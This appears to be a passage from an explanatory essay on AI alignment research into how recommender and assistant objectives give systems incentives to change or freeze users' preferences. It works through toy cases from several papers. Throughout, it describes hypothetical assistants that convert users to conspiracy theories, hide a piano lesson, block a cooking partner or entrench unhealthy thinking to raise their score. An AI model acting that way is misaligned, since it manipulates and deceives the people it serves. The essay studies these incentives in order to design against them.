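Carroll and colleagues use the same structure for Diana, who is tired and lies on the couch scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. When tired, Diana rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she has energy, she rates being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

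Diana's totals are the same as Bob's. Under the real-time objective, the trainer gets Diana to exercise, and under the fixed snapshot, it leaves her on the couch. Someone who is glad that the system leaves Bob alone may still want the trainer to nudge Diana, although others would find the nudging paternalistic. A scoring rule that uses only states, actions and ratings must treat the two cases alike. A fuller description might distinguish them, but Carroll and colleagues expect that designers would find it very hard to collect all the relevant information.

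The fixed snapshot therefore removes the gain from welcome changes as well as unwelcome ones. It can't distinguish a person manipulated into being satisfied from one whose life has improved in a way they didn't want beforehand.

### Why long horizons make steering pay

Converting Bob lowers the system's reward once and raises it at every later step. Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that this pattern leads to influence in a class of deterministic cases with a finite number of states. In each case, the person has two possible cognitive states and starts in the uninfluenced one. They leave it only if the system takes a particular action in a situation it can reach, and they can never go back.

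The theorem compares two averages of real-time reward per step over an endless future. The first is what some policy earns once the person has changed. The second is the most any policy can earn without ever changing the person. If the first is higher, every policy that is best under the real-time objective will influence the person when the horizon is long enough.

Bringing about the change loses a limited number of points, $C$, compared with leaving the person alone. If the change then brings in an extra $g$ points per step, it makes up the loss after about $C/g$ further steps. For Bob this is $110/90$, or about 1.2, so two further steps are enough. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he goes back to his natural state whenever the system stops influencing him, but the same calculation works for him as long as the system never stops.

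The higher average is essential, as another case from Carroll and colleagues shows. An influenced person gives 1 point at every step, while an uninfluenced person gives slightly more than 0 at the first step and then alternates between 2 and 0. Both long-run averages are 1, but influence scores higher when the horizon is an odd number of steps and inaction scores higher when it is even, however long the horizon.

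Theorem 1 means that a designer who uses the real-time objective can't rely on a person's initial dislike of a change to prevent it, because given enough time, even a small advantage per step outweighs a strong objection that counts only once. The theorem describes the best possible policies, which training may not find. It also doesn't imply that the influence is harmful. If exercise changed Diana permanently, her case would meet the theorem's conditions just as a permanent version of Bob's would.

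### Influence in the service of the old preferences

Under the fixed snapshot, neither a person's later satisfaction nor their later misery affects the system's score. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry wouldn't make him happy. He hasn't acted on it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he does become a poet, he will hate it.

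The assistant scores every future step by the preferences of the ambitious Derek, who wants to be a poet, so its best policy is to push him into poetry and keep encouraging him until the horizon ends. Once he is a poet, Derek rates each of those steps −10. Under the real-time objective, which counts those ratings, the best policy is to leave Derek alone, although the same objective would lead the assistant to convert Bob.

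Derek's assistant has moved him away from the preferences it was serving. This is consistent with using a fixed snapshot of those preferences as the standard, because the standard applies to what happens in Derek's life. He most wanted to be a poet, and he placed no separate value on continuing to want that.

If the later Derek rated each step as a poet at −10,000 instead of −10, the assistant's policy would be the same, because his later ratings never enter its score. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a system following the fixed snapshot can score arbitrarily badly on the real-time objective. They have doubts about that objective as a measure of how well someone's life goes, and Bob's case suggests they are right to. They still think it undesirable for a system to keep someone constantly unhappy for the sake of a goal the person no longer has.

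Their clickbait example works similarly. A user who trusts a recommender rates clickbait above ordinary news, but seeing clickbait disillusions the user with the recommendations, and the ratings fall. The snapshot still scores clickbait as the trusting user would, because the model treats trust as part of the cognitive state that the snapshot fixes. The system therefore keeps showing clickbait.

A real-time system that plans only one step ahead would also show clickbait. With a longer horizon it would show news, because clickbait loses more through reduced trust than it gains in extra clicks. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Shortening the horizon is therefore an unreliable substitute for a snapshot, since a two-step horizon protects Bob but a one-step horizon exposes a user to clickbait. Under the fixed snapshot, lengthening the horizon doesn't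 help with clickbait, because the system still scores later steps by the trusting user's ratings.

### When changing the person is still a means

In the third example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, which raises his target to three or four units. Charlie's rating of his situation combines his disappointment at missing the target and his anxiety about water.

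Charlie initially rates his situation at −1. If the assistant frightens him into raising his target to three units, he drinks two, which is what he originally wanted. The fixed snapshot gives this a score of 0, so frightening him is the best policy under that objective. But Charlie now worries more and falls short of his higher target, so he rates the same two units at −5. Under the real-time objective, the best policy is therefore to leave him alone.

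Carroll and colleagues admit that this example is a little implausible. They present it as another case of the same problem as Derek's, but the cause is different. The assistant would score just as well if Derek loved being a poet instead of hating poetry. Charlie's higher target, however, makes him drink more, and the assistant changes Charlie's preference because the change raises its score. This is steering, and the fixed snapshot rewards it.

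The argument for the fixed snapshot compared two plans with the same outside events. In Charlie's case, changing his preferences also changes the outside events, because he acts on what he wants. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the reward function is private, but a person's preferences are not private. The fixed snapshot removes the gain from making people easier to please, but the system may still gain by changing what they do.

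A designer can remove this gain too by holding the person's preferences fixed in the system's forecasts as well as in its score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops a general method of this kind. It calls a part of the world delicate if designers would find it hard to say how that part should be and an agent could easily do harm by deliberately changing it. Political beliefs might be an example. The method scores an action only by the effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

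They illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way is worth 1. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. The redesigned agent scores its options as if the person will stay where they are, so it sees no gain in pushing them and takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

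Farquhar and colleagues treat the frozen model of a user's preferences and current-reward-function optimisation as two uses of the same method, which replaces the delicate state with a fixed value. In Charlie's case, the assistant's incentive to frighten him depends on where it uses that fixed value. If it uses his original preferences only for scoring, it gains by frightening him. If it also predicts his behaviour as though his target will stay at two, it expects him to drink one unit whatever it tells him, so it gains nothing by frightening him. But its forecast is then wrong whenever his target does change, and it would also see no benefit in honest advice that raised his target.

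### Two meanings of "incentive"

Everitt, Carey and colleagues conclude that their redesigned recommender has no incentive to influence its user's opinions. Carroll and colleagues reject the idea that scoring by initial preferences removes every incentive to influence people. The two groups reach different conclusions largely because they define "incentive" differently.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues give a formal definition of using a change as a means to a higher score, which they call an instrumental control incentive. To find out whether a system has one for some variable $X$, such as a person's preferences, suppose that it follows its best policy but that $X$ responds as if the system had made some other decision $d$. Everything else responds to what the system really does. If $U$ is the system's total score and $U_{X_d}$ is the total it would get in this mixed situation, the system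 has the incentive when, for some $d$ and every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U],$$

given what the system knows when it decides.

Bob's example illustrates this if we treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision. Under the real-time objective over three steps, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories, which scores 100. If the system showed him the same material but his preferences developed as if it had done nothing, the score would be −300. The scores differ, so the system has an incentive to control his preferences. Under the fixed snapshot, the best policy is to do nothing, which scores 30. The score would still be 30 if his preferences developed as if he had seen conspiracy theories, so the system has no incentive to control them.

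This definition leaves out side effects, even those that every optimal policy produces.

Carroll and colleagues' comparison with inaction, which counts side effects too, becomes their Definition 7. Let $\xi^\theta=(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1})$ be the whole sequence of cognitive states the person goes through. An objective creates an incentive for influence if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

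where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the inaction policy. Applied to the fixed snapshot, the two definitions give these verdicts:

| Person | Best policy under the fixed snapshot | Is changing preferences a means to score? | Do preferences differ from those under inaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, starting unconverted | Do nothing | No | No |
| Derek | Push him into poetry | No | Yes |
| Clickbait user | Show clickbait | No | Yes |
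| Charlie | Frighten him into a higher target | Yes | Yes |

People who accept the two models can agree on what the system will do to Derek and the clickbait user, but the definitions differ on whether to call the result an incentive or a side effect. In Charlie's case there is an incentive under both definitions, so the choice of definition doesn't explain everything that goes wrong with the fixed snapshot.

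Carroll and colleagues also distinguish the definitions by viewpoint. Earlier definitions concern the causal structure of the training setup, and whether an agent could learn there that changing people brings reward. Definition 7 concerns what happens to people in the real environment when the system follows its best policy.

Carroll and colleagues call Definition 7 the broader definition, and it does cover side effects, but it can miss an instrumental control incentive. Suppose a recommender uses the real-time objective and plans more than one step ahead. It shows news instead of clickbait because the user's trust will bring in more reward later. The recommender has an instrumental control incentive because it influences the user's state of mind as a means to a higher score. But Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as inaction in this example, so the recommender has the same effect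 on the user as inaction, and under Definition 7 it has no incentive for influence.

The result also depends on the choice of inaction policy. Carroll and colleagues chose news because they expect a recommender based on upvotes to show it by default, but they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, a system that showed news would count as influencing the user. The other definition needs no default, so it avoids this problem, but it does not flag what happened to Derek.

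### When side effects matter

Removing an instrumental control incentive makes people safe only if the remaining side effects are mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability. They compare a delicate but stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but not if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves even while many others try to influence them.

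Their own recommender simulation lacks this stability. Simulated users become more interested in whatever topics they see, and the recommender learns to predict their clicks. Scoring the recommender by the users' starting preferences reduced the drift in their preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But some drift remained, because an accurate recommender keeps showing users the topics they already like. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift.

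Side effects can also push consistently in one direction. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user whose present view of the world makes them most interested in content that would also radicalise them. A recommender that served those interests would radicalise the user even though it gained nothing from the change. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is hard to prove, and that whether it holds is an empirical question and a matter of degree.

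Where stability fails, a designer may have to restrict the system's behaviour as well as change its score. Kanwal and Tran propose limiting which policies a system may use, based on how far a policy shifts a person's preferences or beliefs and whether it sets their short-term wants against their longer-term values. Such a limit could rule out the policy that makes Derek a poet, even though that policy scores highest by his initial preferences.

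## Why the system gains by keeping a person as they are

Under the fixed snapshot, a person's later behaviour affects the system's score, but their later satisfaction doesn't. People whose preferences change usually start to live differently, and the system rates their new life by their old preferences. If the new life rates poorly by those preferences, the system scores higher by preventing the change.

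### A free piano lesson

In an invented example, Mara values an evening of chess at 10 and an evening of piano at 2, so she plays chess every evening. Her AI assistant finds out about a free piano lesson this afternoon. If Mara goes, there is a 50% chance that she will become a pianist who values an evening of piano at 12 and plays every evening. If the lesson doesn't change her, she will keep playing chess. The assistant plans ten evenings ahead.

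If Mara never hears about the lesson, her ten evenings of chess score 100 by her current preferences. If she goes, the expected score is

$$0.5\cdot(10\cdot 10)+0.5\cdot(10\cdot 2)=60.$$

Hiding the lesson is therefore worth up to 40 points. It is worth less if Mara might have stayed at home anyway.

Under the real-time objective, the pianist's evenings would count as 12 each, so the expected total would be 110 if Mara went to the lesson and 100 if she never heard about it. The assistant would recommend the lesson because changing her adds 10 points. This would be steering, although Mara might be glad of the result. Under the fixed snapshot, the assistant would instead gain 40 points by keeping her as she is.

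The 40 points are a product of four numbers. Let $p$ be the chance that Mara goes if she hears about the lesson, $q$ the chance that it changes her, and $N$ the number of evenings left. Let $d$ be the difference between how her current preferences rate her old evenings and her new ones. Hiding the lesson then gains

$$p\,q\,N\,d = 1\cdot 0.5\cdot 10\cdot 8 = 40.$$

Over a hundred evenings it would gain 400. How much the pianist enjoys the piano appears nowhere in the formula.

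If $d$ is negative, the assistant gains by promoting the change, as happened with Derek, whose original preferences favoured the life of a poet. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) warns that optimising for a person's current preferences risks shifting those preferences in undesirable ways, which fits Derek's case. With the same objective, the assistant opposes a change in Mara's case, because it favours whichever later version of Mara would behave best by her present standard.

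### People act on their preferences

In the theory of reward tampering, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function. This seems to rule out any gain from keeping a person as they are, but the result assumes that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions.

A computer program that nobody else reads can meet this condition, but Mara's preferences can't, because she acts on them too. She decides how to spend her evenings, what to buy and whom to see, and she can switch the assistant off.

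Everitt, Hutter and colleagues state the privacy assumption for an agent's own reward function. For an agent that learns a user's preferences, they also assume that those preferences don't affect the state of the world. But the preferences in that model are fixed, so the agent couldn't change them anyway. The claim that the privacy assumption fails for a person who can change is an inference from their work, not one of their results.

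The dynamic-reward model already allows for this failure, because its transition rule lets a person's current cognitive state affect the next state of the outside world. Some AI methods rely on this effect. Carroll and colleagues mention one that infers what people want from the state of their surroundings, which works only if people arrange their surroundings to suit their preferences.

### Three routes to a lower score

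A change in Mara's preferences can lower the assistant's score through the assistant's later actions, through Mara's actions, or directly. Each is a separate path in a causal influence diagram. Let $A_1$ be the assistant's present action, $\theta_2$ Mara's preferences after that action, $S_3$ the later state of the world, and $R$ the score that her present preferences, $\theta_1$, assign to that state.

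The route through the assistant's later actions is

$$A_1\to\theta_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R.$$

Suppose the assistant plans Mara's evenings, she always follows the plan, and the assistant checks her preferences again each day. If she becomes a pianist, it will start to schedule piano. A TI-considering assistant predicts this and scores each of those evenings as 2 by her current preferences, so it has a reason to hide the lesson. This is Omohundro's argument for why an agent protects its own goals, applied to an assistant whose goals come from a person. The argument doesn't apply to a TI-ignoring assistant, which plans as if it will keep scheduling chess.

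*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) demonstrates this route for an agent's own reward function in a simulated toy universe. The agent could create successor agents with other reward functions. It avoided doing so whenever the successor's reward function was "materially different", meaning that the successor would choose actions that no longer served the original function. The agent also had an incentive to block physical processes that would corrupt its reward function if it did nothing. Similarly, an assistant could gain by blocking a change in Mara that it had no part in causing, such as one brought about by a friend.

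The route through Mara's actions is

$$A_1\to\theta_2\to H_2\to S_3\to R,$$

where $H_2$ is what Mara herself does. It exists because her preferences aren't private. TI-ignoring planning doesn't close it, because that method concerns only the assistant's later actions. The assistant plans as if it will go on serving today's preferences, but it still predicts the world as accurately as it can, and the world includes a Mara who may take up the piano.

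The table shows the expected scores as the assistant calculates them, first if it tells Mara about the lesson and then if it hides it:

| Assistant | It plans Mara's evenings: tell / hide | Mara plans her own: tell / hide |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed snapshot | 100 / 100 | 60 / 100 |
| Re-read snapshot, TI-considering | 60 / 100 | 60 / 100 |
| Re-read snapshot, TI-ignoring | 100 / 100 | 60 / 100 |

When Mara plans her own evenings, all three assistants gain 40 points by hiding the lesson. When the assistant plans them, only the TI-considering one does. The fixed-snapshot assistant is then indifferent to hiding the lesson, but for an unattractive reason. It will schedule chess even if Mara becomes a pianist, so it doesn't need to influence her preferences to control how she spends her evenings.

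The direct route is

$$A_1\to\theta_2\to R.$$

The system can gain by preserving a person's preferences when that person already cares about what they will value later. Suppose Mara doesn't want to lose her love of chess, and would subtract 1 point for every evening she no longer loves it, however she spends that evening. Even an assistant that could make her play chess every night would gain $0.5\cdot 10\cdot 1=5$ points by hiding the lesson. This breaks the assumption that a reward function is state-based, because the score depends directly on her later preferences.

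In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call preferences of this kind "preference-change preferences" and argue for a new field of research on how AI systems change what people want. The dynamic-reward model leaves these preferences out because its reward functions rate outside states and actions but not the person's later cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting reward functions rate the transition from one reward function to another, which could capture a person's views about legitimate influence.

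The direct route can also favour change, because people often want to learn and to develop new tastes. When Mara's assistant protects her love of chess because she wants it protected, it is at least doing what she wants. The route through her own actions doesn't depend on such a wish, so the assistant would gain by keeping Mara a chess player even if she had no view about whether she should stay one.

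### The robot that blocks an onion

Carroll and colleagues work through an example of the route through a person's actions, using a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. A human and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three onions in a pot, and then someone fetches a plate and delivers the soup to the counter. A finished dish is worth 25 points. The human also enjoys some tasks more than others, so the human's reward for a step is

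$$R_\theta=\Delta\text{score}+\theta\cdot[\text{human delivers an onion}]+(1-\theta)\cdot[\text{human delivers a plate}].$$

Each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A human with $\theta=0$ enjoys only delivering plates, and one with $\theta=1$ enjoys only delivering onions.

People in this model come to like what they do. When the human delivers an onion, $\theta$ moves halfway to 1, and when the human delivers a plate, it moves halfway to 0:

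$$\theta_{t+1}=\tfrac12(1+\theta_t)\ \text{(onion)},\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\tfrac12\theta_t\ \text{(plate)}.$$

Suppose the human starts at $\theta=0$, wanders into a far corner of the kitchen, finds nothing of interest there, and decides to go back. There are onions on the way, and dropping one into a pot would take almost no effort and help the team's score. But it would also raise $\theta$ to ½. The human would then be more interested in onions and prefer to work on the other side of the kitchen.

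The robot's fixed snapshot gives a point for each plate the human delivers and nothing for onions. The robot therefore has an incentive to stop the human from putting the onion in the pot, or from picking it up at all.

A single onion matters this much because each plate of soup needs three onions. At $\theta=½$, the human gets 1.5 points of enjoyment from delivering a dish's onions and 0.5 from delivering its plate. Delivering the onions for a dish becomes more enjoyable than delivering its plate once $\theta$ passes ¼, so one onion is enough to change which the human enjoys more.

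Under the real-time objective, the robot also limits the same human's freedom to find out what is enjoyable, but it pushes in the opposite direction. It gains by making the human prefer onions, because there are more onions than plates to deliver, and so more deliveries to enjoy. It could do this by blocking the plates until the human gives up and starts delivering onions.

The point values also limit how much the robot would sacrifice to keep the human the same. If the human switched completely to onions and the team made just as many dishes, the snapshot score would fall by 1 point per dish, but each dish would still earn 25. The robot would give up a whole dish to prevent the switch only if it expected the game to last for more than 26 dishes. It would be more willing to block the onion if doing so lost the team few points. Carroll and colleagues worked through this example on paper without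 training a robot to play it, so it shows what the objective rewards, not what training would produce.

### Bob after he recovers

An AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Scoring the future by a fixed snapshot of his preferences worked well for him when he started out unconverted. But if he is already converted when the system takes the snapshot, each step in which it shows him conspiracy theories scores 100 and each step in which it doesn't scores −100, so the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing them to him.

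Carroll and colleagues then suppose that Bob recovers, perhaps through a small random change in his state of mind. He no longer wants to see the material and rates it at −100. The system still scores it at 100, so the best policy is to show it to him and turn him back into a conspiracy theorist.

The system reconverts Bob as a side effect of serving his old preferences, which differs from its reason for hiding Mara's lesson. Bob has no actions in the model, and he can't look away. Showing him conspiracy theories scores 100 whether he believes them or not, so his recovery wouldn't lower the system's score.

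If Bob could close the app when he recovered, the system would gain by preventing his recovery. Each step without conspiracy theories would score −100 instead of 100, so keeping him converted would score 200 points more per step than letting him recover. Real users can close an app, so a realistic version of Bob's case is worse than the one in the model.

Mara's assistant could also gain by reversing a change. Suppose she hears about the lesson from a neighbour and becomes a pianist with seven evenings left. Under the fixed snapshot, turning her back into a chess player is worth $7\cdot 8=56$ points. Hiding the lesson with ten evenings left was worth only 40 points, because at that stage the change was a 50% risk and not yet a certainty.

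### The therapy chatbot

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, developers learn a reward function from a user's current preferences, then train a therapy chatbot to maximize it over long simulated conversations. If the user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if the user would have come to question them later.

Encouragement scores well here because Charlie approves of it at the start, and it may entrench his thinking as a side effect, as with Bob. The chatbot would have a stronger incentive to prevent Charlie's doubts if they made him talk differently, for example by rejecting advice he used to like. Whether it learned to prevent them would depend on the simulated conversations. If the simulated Charlie never changed his mind, the chatbot would get no practice in training at stopping him from doing so.

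People often use a therapy chatbot or an educational assistant because they want it to change them, and Carroll and colleagues say that beneficial influence may be the main value of such systems. An objective that rewards the chatbot for pleasing Charlie as he was on the first day can therefore defeat the chatbot's purpose.

The problem also arises when preferences have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* asks how an AI system should treat such preferences. Suppose a woman has learned to prefer staying at home because her family punishes her for going out. An assistant that scored her future by this current preference would give evenings out a low score, and it could raise its score by discouraging friendships that might lead to them.

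### Lock-in for one person and for a society

Carroll and colleagues call these effects reward lock-in, meaning that a person is "unnaturally kept" with a particular reward function during an interaction with an AI system. The term is broader than preference freezing because it covers Bob, whose recovery wouldn't lower the system's score, as well as Mara, whose new hobby would.

Carroll and colleagues adapted the term "reward lock-in" from value lock-in, which Toby Ord, William MacAskill and others discuss as a possible result of advanced AI. Reward lock-in happens to one person rather than a whole society, and it could happen much sooner. They note that the two might overlap if people used a system for long periods and it spread throughout society. Millions of assistants could each keep their own user's tastes in place without any of them having a goal for society.

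Other writers on alignment treat keeping people the same as a failure in its own right. Kanwal and Tran list preference lock-in alongside manipulation and belief distortion. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems must avoid both causing illegitimate changes in people's values and preventing legitimate ones.

The society-wide version could arise directly if one AI system served everybody. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) proposes an AI that scores possible futures by the values people hold now. The AI models each living person. Each modelled person explores a simulation of a possible future and rates it between 0 and 1, and the AI combines the ratings. As with any scoring by current values, the AI gains nothing by making people easier to please, and because it counts only people alive now, it also gains nothing by creating new people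 with undemanding tastes.

Hibbard saw that this standard would go out of date because humanity's values will evolve. He wrote that it would be a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world "to serve our old values", and asked whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He concluded that the AI must relearn people's values periodically.

People's values affect the world through their actions, which adds a second danger to the one Hibbard described. People whose values had changed would vote, protest and build institutions accordingly. An AI that still scored the world by their old values could gain by preventing that change. The same applies to people born after the snapshot, whose values wouldn't count but whose actions would affect the world the AI was scoring.

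### What keeping someone the same can involve

The simplest method is to withhold information, as Mara's assistant does. This can be hard to detect, because any assistant leaves out almost everything it could mention. It can also fall outside Carroll and colleagues' Definition 7, which compares the system's policy with an inaction policy. If Mara would hear about the lesson only from the assistant, saying nothing is inaction. Her preferences develop the same way under both policies, so the system has no incentive for influence under the definition.

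The definition of an instrumental control incentive does cover this case. If the assistant hid the lesson but Mara's preferences developed as if it had told her, the expected score would fall from 100 to 60, so controlling her preferences is a means to a higher score. Both definitions would apply if a poster in the hallway advertised the lesson and the assistant had it taken down.

A system could also steer someone away from people or experiences that might change them. An assistant that manages Mara's calendar could arrange a chess match for the evening when a musical friend is in town. This wouldn't look like interference, since Mara would enjoy the match and the choice would score highly by her current preferences.

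Reassurance can serve the same purpose. In the first section's example, an assistant with a real-time objective soothed Alice's worries about her health to make her easier to please. A fixed snapshot of her preferences could reward the same soothing if the system took it while she was relaxed, when she rated a week of fast food at 4 and a week of healthy meals at 0. If her worries came back and she started to cook for herself, each healthy week would score 4 points less than a week of fast food, so the assistant would gain by telling her there was nothing to worry about. An observer who saw only the soothing couldn't tell whether the assistant was changing Alice's preferences or preserving them.

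Restricting options is the most direct method, and the robot uses it when it stands between the human and the onions. An assistant with control over purchases could fail to order sheet music or make a piano app hard to find. Under the fixed snapshot, a restriction can raise the score either by preventing a new preference from forming or by preventing the person from acting on one that has already formed.

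### When the gain is small or absent

The formula for Mara's lesson, $p\,q\,N\,d$, shows when the incentive weakens. The incentive disappears if the system can't affect whether the person changes. Carroll and colleagues call a person's reward function uninfluenceable when it would develop the same way under every policy the system could follow. Mara's love of chess is probably close to uninfluenceable by a weather app.

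The incentive also disappears if the change makes no difference to anything the snapshot rates, so that $d$ is zero. If Mara's current preferences rated all chess openings equally, the assistant would have no reason to interfere if she came to prefer a different one. This matches the result in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* that the agent resisted only material differences. A system with a narrow task can ignore many changes in taste, while one that assists with someone's whole life can ignore fewer.

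A short horizon reduces $N$. If the assistant planned only for this evening, hiding the lesson would gain 4 points instead of 40. If Mara needed a month of practice before she preferred the piano, an assistant that planned a week ahead would gain nothing by hiding it. But lock-in can still happen as a side effect with a short horizon. A system that looked only one step ahead would still show Bob conspiracy theories once he had been converted.

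The system will also leave the person alone if interfering loses more points than it gains. Suppose that Mara hates having things hidden from her and would take off 50 points for it. Hiding the lesson would then score 50 and telling her would score 60, so the assistant would tell her. The snapshot includes this objection because Mara holds it now.

This protection works only if the learned reward function includes her objection. Developers who learn that function from clicks or ratings see only how Mara responds to what the assistant shows her, and she can't respond to a lesson she never heard about. Even if the developers measured her objection correctly, the 400 points gained by hiding the lesson across a hundred evenings would outweigh it. A designer could add a separate rule against deception, but the rule would have to cover silence and well-timed chess matches as well as lies.

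A system must also be able to find the strategy of keeping a person as they are. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say that instrumental goals matter mainly for systems capable enough to use them, though they leave open whether this takes advanced causal reasoning. A system trained by trial and error might learn that certain topics lead to lower scores, and avoid them, without an explicit model of how people change. It would need to have interacted with enough people who changed, over long enough periods, for the pattern to show up in its rewards.

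Finally, the person's present preferences may favour the change, as when Mara already wants to learn an instrument. Or the designer may hold Mara's preferences fixed in the system's forecasts. This removes the gain from hiding the lesson, just as it removed the gain from frightening Charlie about dehydration.

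## Whether reading preferences again at every step cures the problem

The fixed snapshot can freeze a person's preferences partly because the system never reads them again. Under the re-read snapshot, the system reads them before every action, so once Mara has become a pianist, her assistant starts to value her piano evenings. This limits some of the harm, but each time the system plans, it still scores the whole future by a single reading.

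### The procedure

At each step, the system reads the person's preferences, plans as if it will keep serving those preferences, takes the first action of the plan, and then reads the preferences again.

Carroll and colleagues give this rule in an appendix on replanning and call it essentially identical to TI-ignoring current-reward-function optimisation. But in another appendix they match that method to the fixed snapshot, citing Algorithm 5 of the reward-tampering paper by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues. The two comparisons can't both be right, because this rule and the fixed snapshot treat some people differently.

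The pseudo-code in a 2019 version of the paper shows that an agent that runs the algorithm at every step follows the re-read snapshot, although each single run plans like the fixed snapshot. Algorithm 5 infers a reward function $\Theta_t$ from all the feedback the user has given so far, $D_1,\dots,D_t$. It simulates every possible policy and picks the one whose simulated states have the highest total reward under $\Theta_t$. But it returns only $A_t$, the action for the current step. To choose the next action, the agent has to run the algorithm again with new feedback, and so with a new reward function.

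Algorithm 5 uses old feedback as well as new, on the assumption that the user's real preferences never change and more feedback therefore gives a better estimate. This can go wrong when preferences do change. Suppose Mara rated 30 evenings as a chess player and has since rated 10 as a pianist. A reward model fitted to as many of her ratings as possible will still show that she prefers chess. A designer who wants to follow her changes has to give old ratings less weight, which leaves less evidence for each new reading of her preferences.

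### The same people under both versions

Carroll and colleagues work out the best policies for their examples under both versions:

| Person at the start | Fixed snapshot | Re-read snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, unconverted | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Bob, converted | Shows him conspiracy theories, even if he recovers | Shows him conspiracy theories unless he recovers |
| Derek, ambitious | Pushes him into poetry and keeps him there | Pushes him into poetry, then stops once he is unhappy |
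| Clickbait user, trusting | Shows clickbait throughout | Shows clickbait, then news once the user is disillusioned |
| Diana, tired | Leaves her on the couch | Leaves her on the couch |

In their table for the fixed snapshot, the assistant would push Derek into poetry even if he were unhappy when it took the snapshot. This contradicts another row of the same table, where leaving him alone is the best policy according to the preferences he has when unhappy.

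Reading preferences again at every step helps after they have changed. Once Bob recovers, he stays recovered, and Derek's misery affects the assistant's choices as soon as the assistant reads it. But the assistant still pushes Derek into poetry in the first place, because his preferences favour it while he is ambitious. If giving up poetry revived his ambition, the assistant would push him into it again. Likewise, if a run of news restored the user's trust, the recommender would go back to clickbait.

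For Charlie, re-reading makes things worse. Under the fixed snapshot, the assistant frightens him into a target of three units of water a day and stops there, because he then drinks the two he originally wanted. Under the re-read snapshot, the assistant next finds that he wants to drink three units, and the best action by those preferences is to frighten him into a target of four, the highest in the model. He ends up drinking one unit more than he originally wanted, with more anxiety. This escalation follows from Carroll and colleagues' own list of the best action for each of his targets, although they say that his case has the same outcome under both versions.

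### Changes that never reach the next reading

Reading preferences again can only detect a change that has already happened, and the system acts before the change happens. If Mara plans her own evenings, her assistant gains 40 points by hiding the piano lesson. When it reads her preferences again the next day, she still prefers chess because it hid the lesson, so it has the same reason to hide the next lesson.

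Suppose a neighbour tells Mara about the lesson and she becomes a pianist with seven evenings left. The fixed-snapshot assistant gains 56 points by turning her back into a chess player. If, as a pianist, she rates an evening of chess at 3 and an evening of piano at 12, the re-reading assistant would lose $7\cdot(12-3)=63$ points by doing the same. It therefore has no reason to undo the change, but it now has a reason to keep her a pianist.

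An assistant that re-reads preferences at every step therefore slows change but doesn't make it impossible. Suppose Mara has a 10% chance each month of coming across something that would change her preferences, so the change takes ten months on average. An assistant that blocks nine out of ten of these encounters raises the average to a hundred months. If a change gets through, the re-reading assistant accepts it, while the fixed-snapshot assistant tries to reverse it. This advantage shrinks as assistants get better at blocking, because fewer changes get through.

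Replanning can also postpone an action forever. Carroll and colleagues describe an agent that can stay where it is and earn 1 point per step, or leave for a larger reward and earn nothing afterwards. If the task has a fixed end, the agent should stay until the last step and then leave. An agent that always plans several steps ahead never leaves, because the last step of its plan moves later each time it replans.

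The same thing could happen with Mara's lesson. Suppose the lessons run every day, her assistant plans ten evenings ahead, and she would take 1 point off any plan in which it never tells her about them. The highest-scoring plan is to tell her after the tenth evening, when a new hobby can no longer affect the score. But each day the assistant plans again and the ten evenings start a day later, so it puts off telling her indefinitely.

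These examples assume that the system ignores the effect of later readings on its own actions. A TI-considering system, which plans for that effect, may avoid the readings. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate this in their gridworld of rocks and diamonds by adding an expert, who gives correct feedback, and a fool, who approves of everything. In one variant, both chase the agent to give it feedback. A TI-considering agent runs from both until one catches it, then adopts that person's standard and runs only from the other. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to run from either, so Everitt, Hutter and colleagues prefer that design for agents that learn from feedback.

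### When the person asks for more of the same

Carroll and colleagues warn that even a newly trained reward model may not free someone whose preferences the system has already locked in, because that person may ask for things to stay as they are. Once converted, Bob truthfully reports that he wants conspiracy theories. Reading his preferences more often would produce the same answer and wouldn't show whether he developed this preference on his own or because of the system.

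Everitt, Hutter and colleagues discuss a similar problem with bad feedback in another variant, where the expert and the fool stay in place and a TI-ignoring agent wanders until it happens to meet one of them. The agent usually learns the right standard, because it is more likely to meet the expert. But if the fool's feedback made the agent keep visiting the fool and avoid the expert, a single visit could mislead it permanently. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues recommend feedback that doesn't depend on where the agent is, so that the expert can warn it about the fool from a distance.

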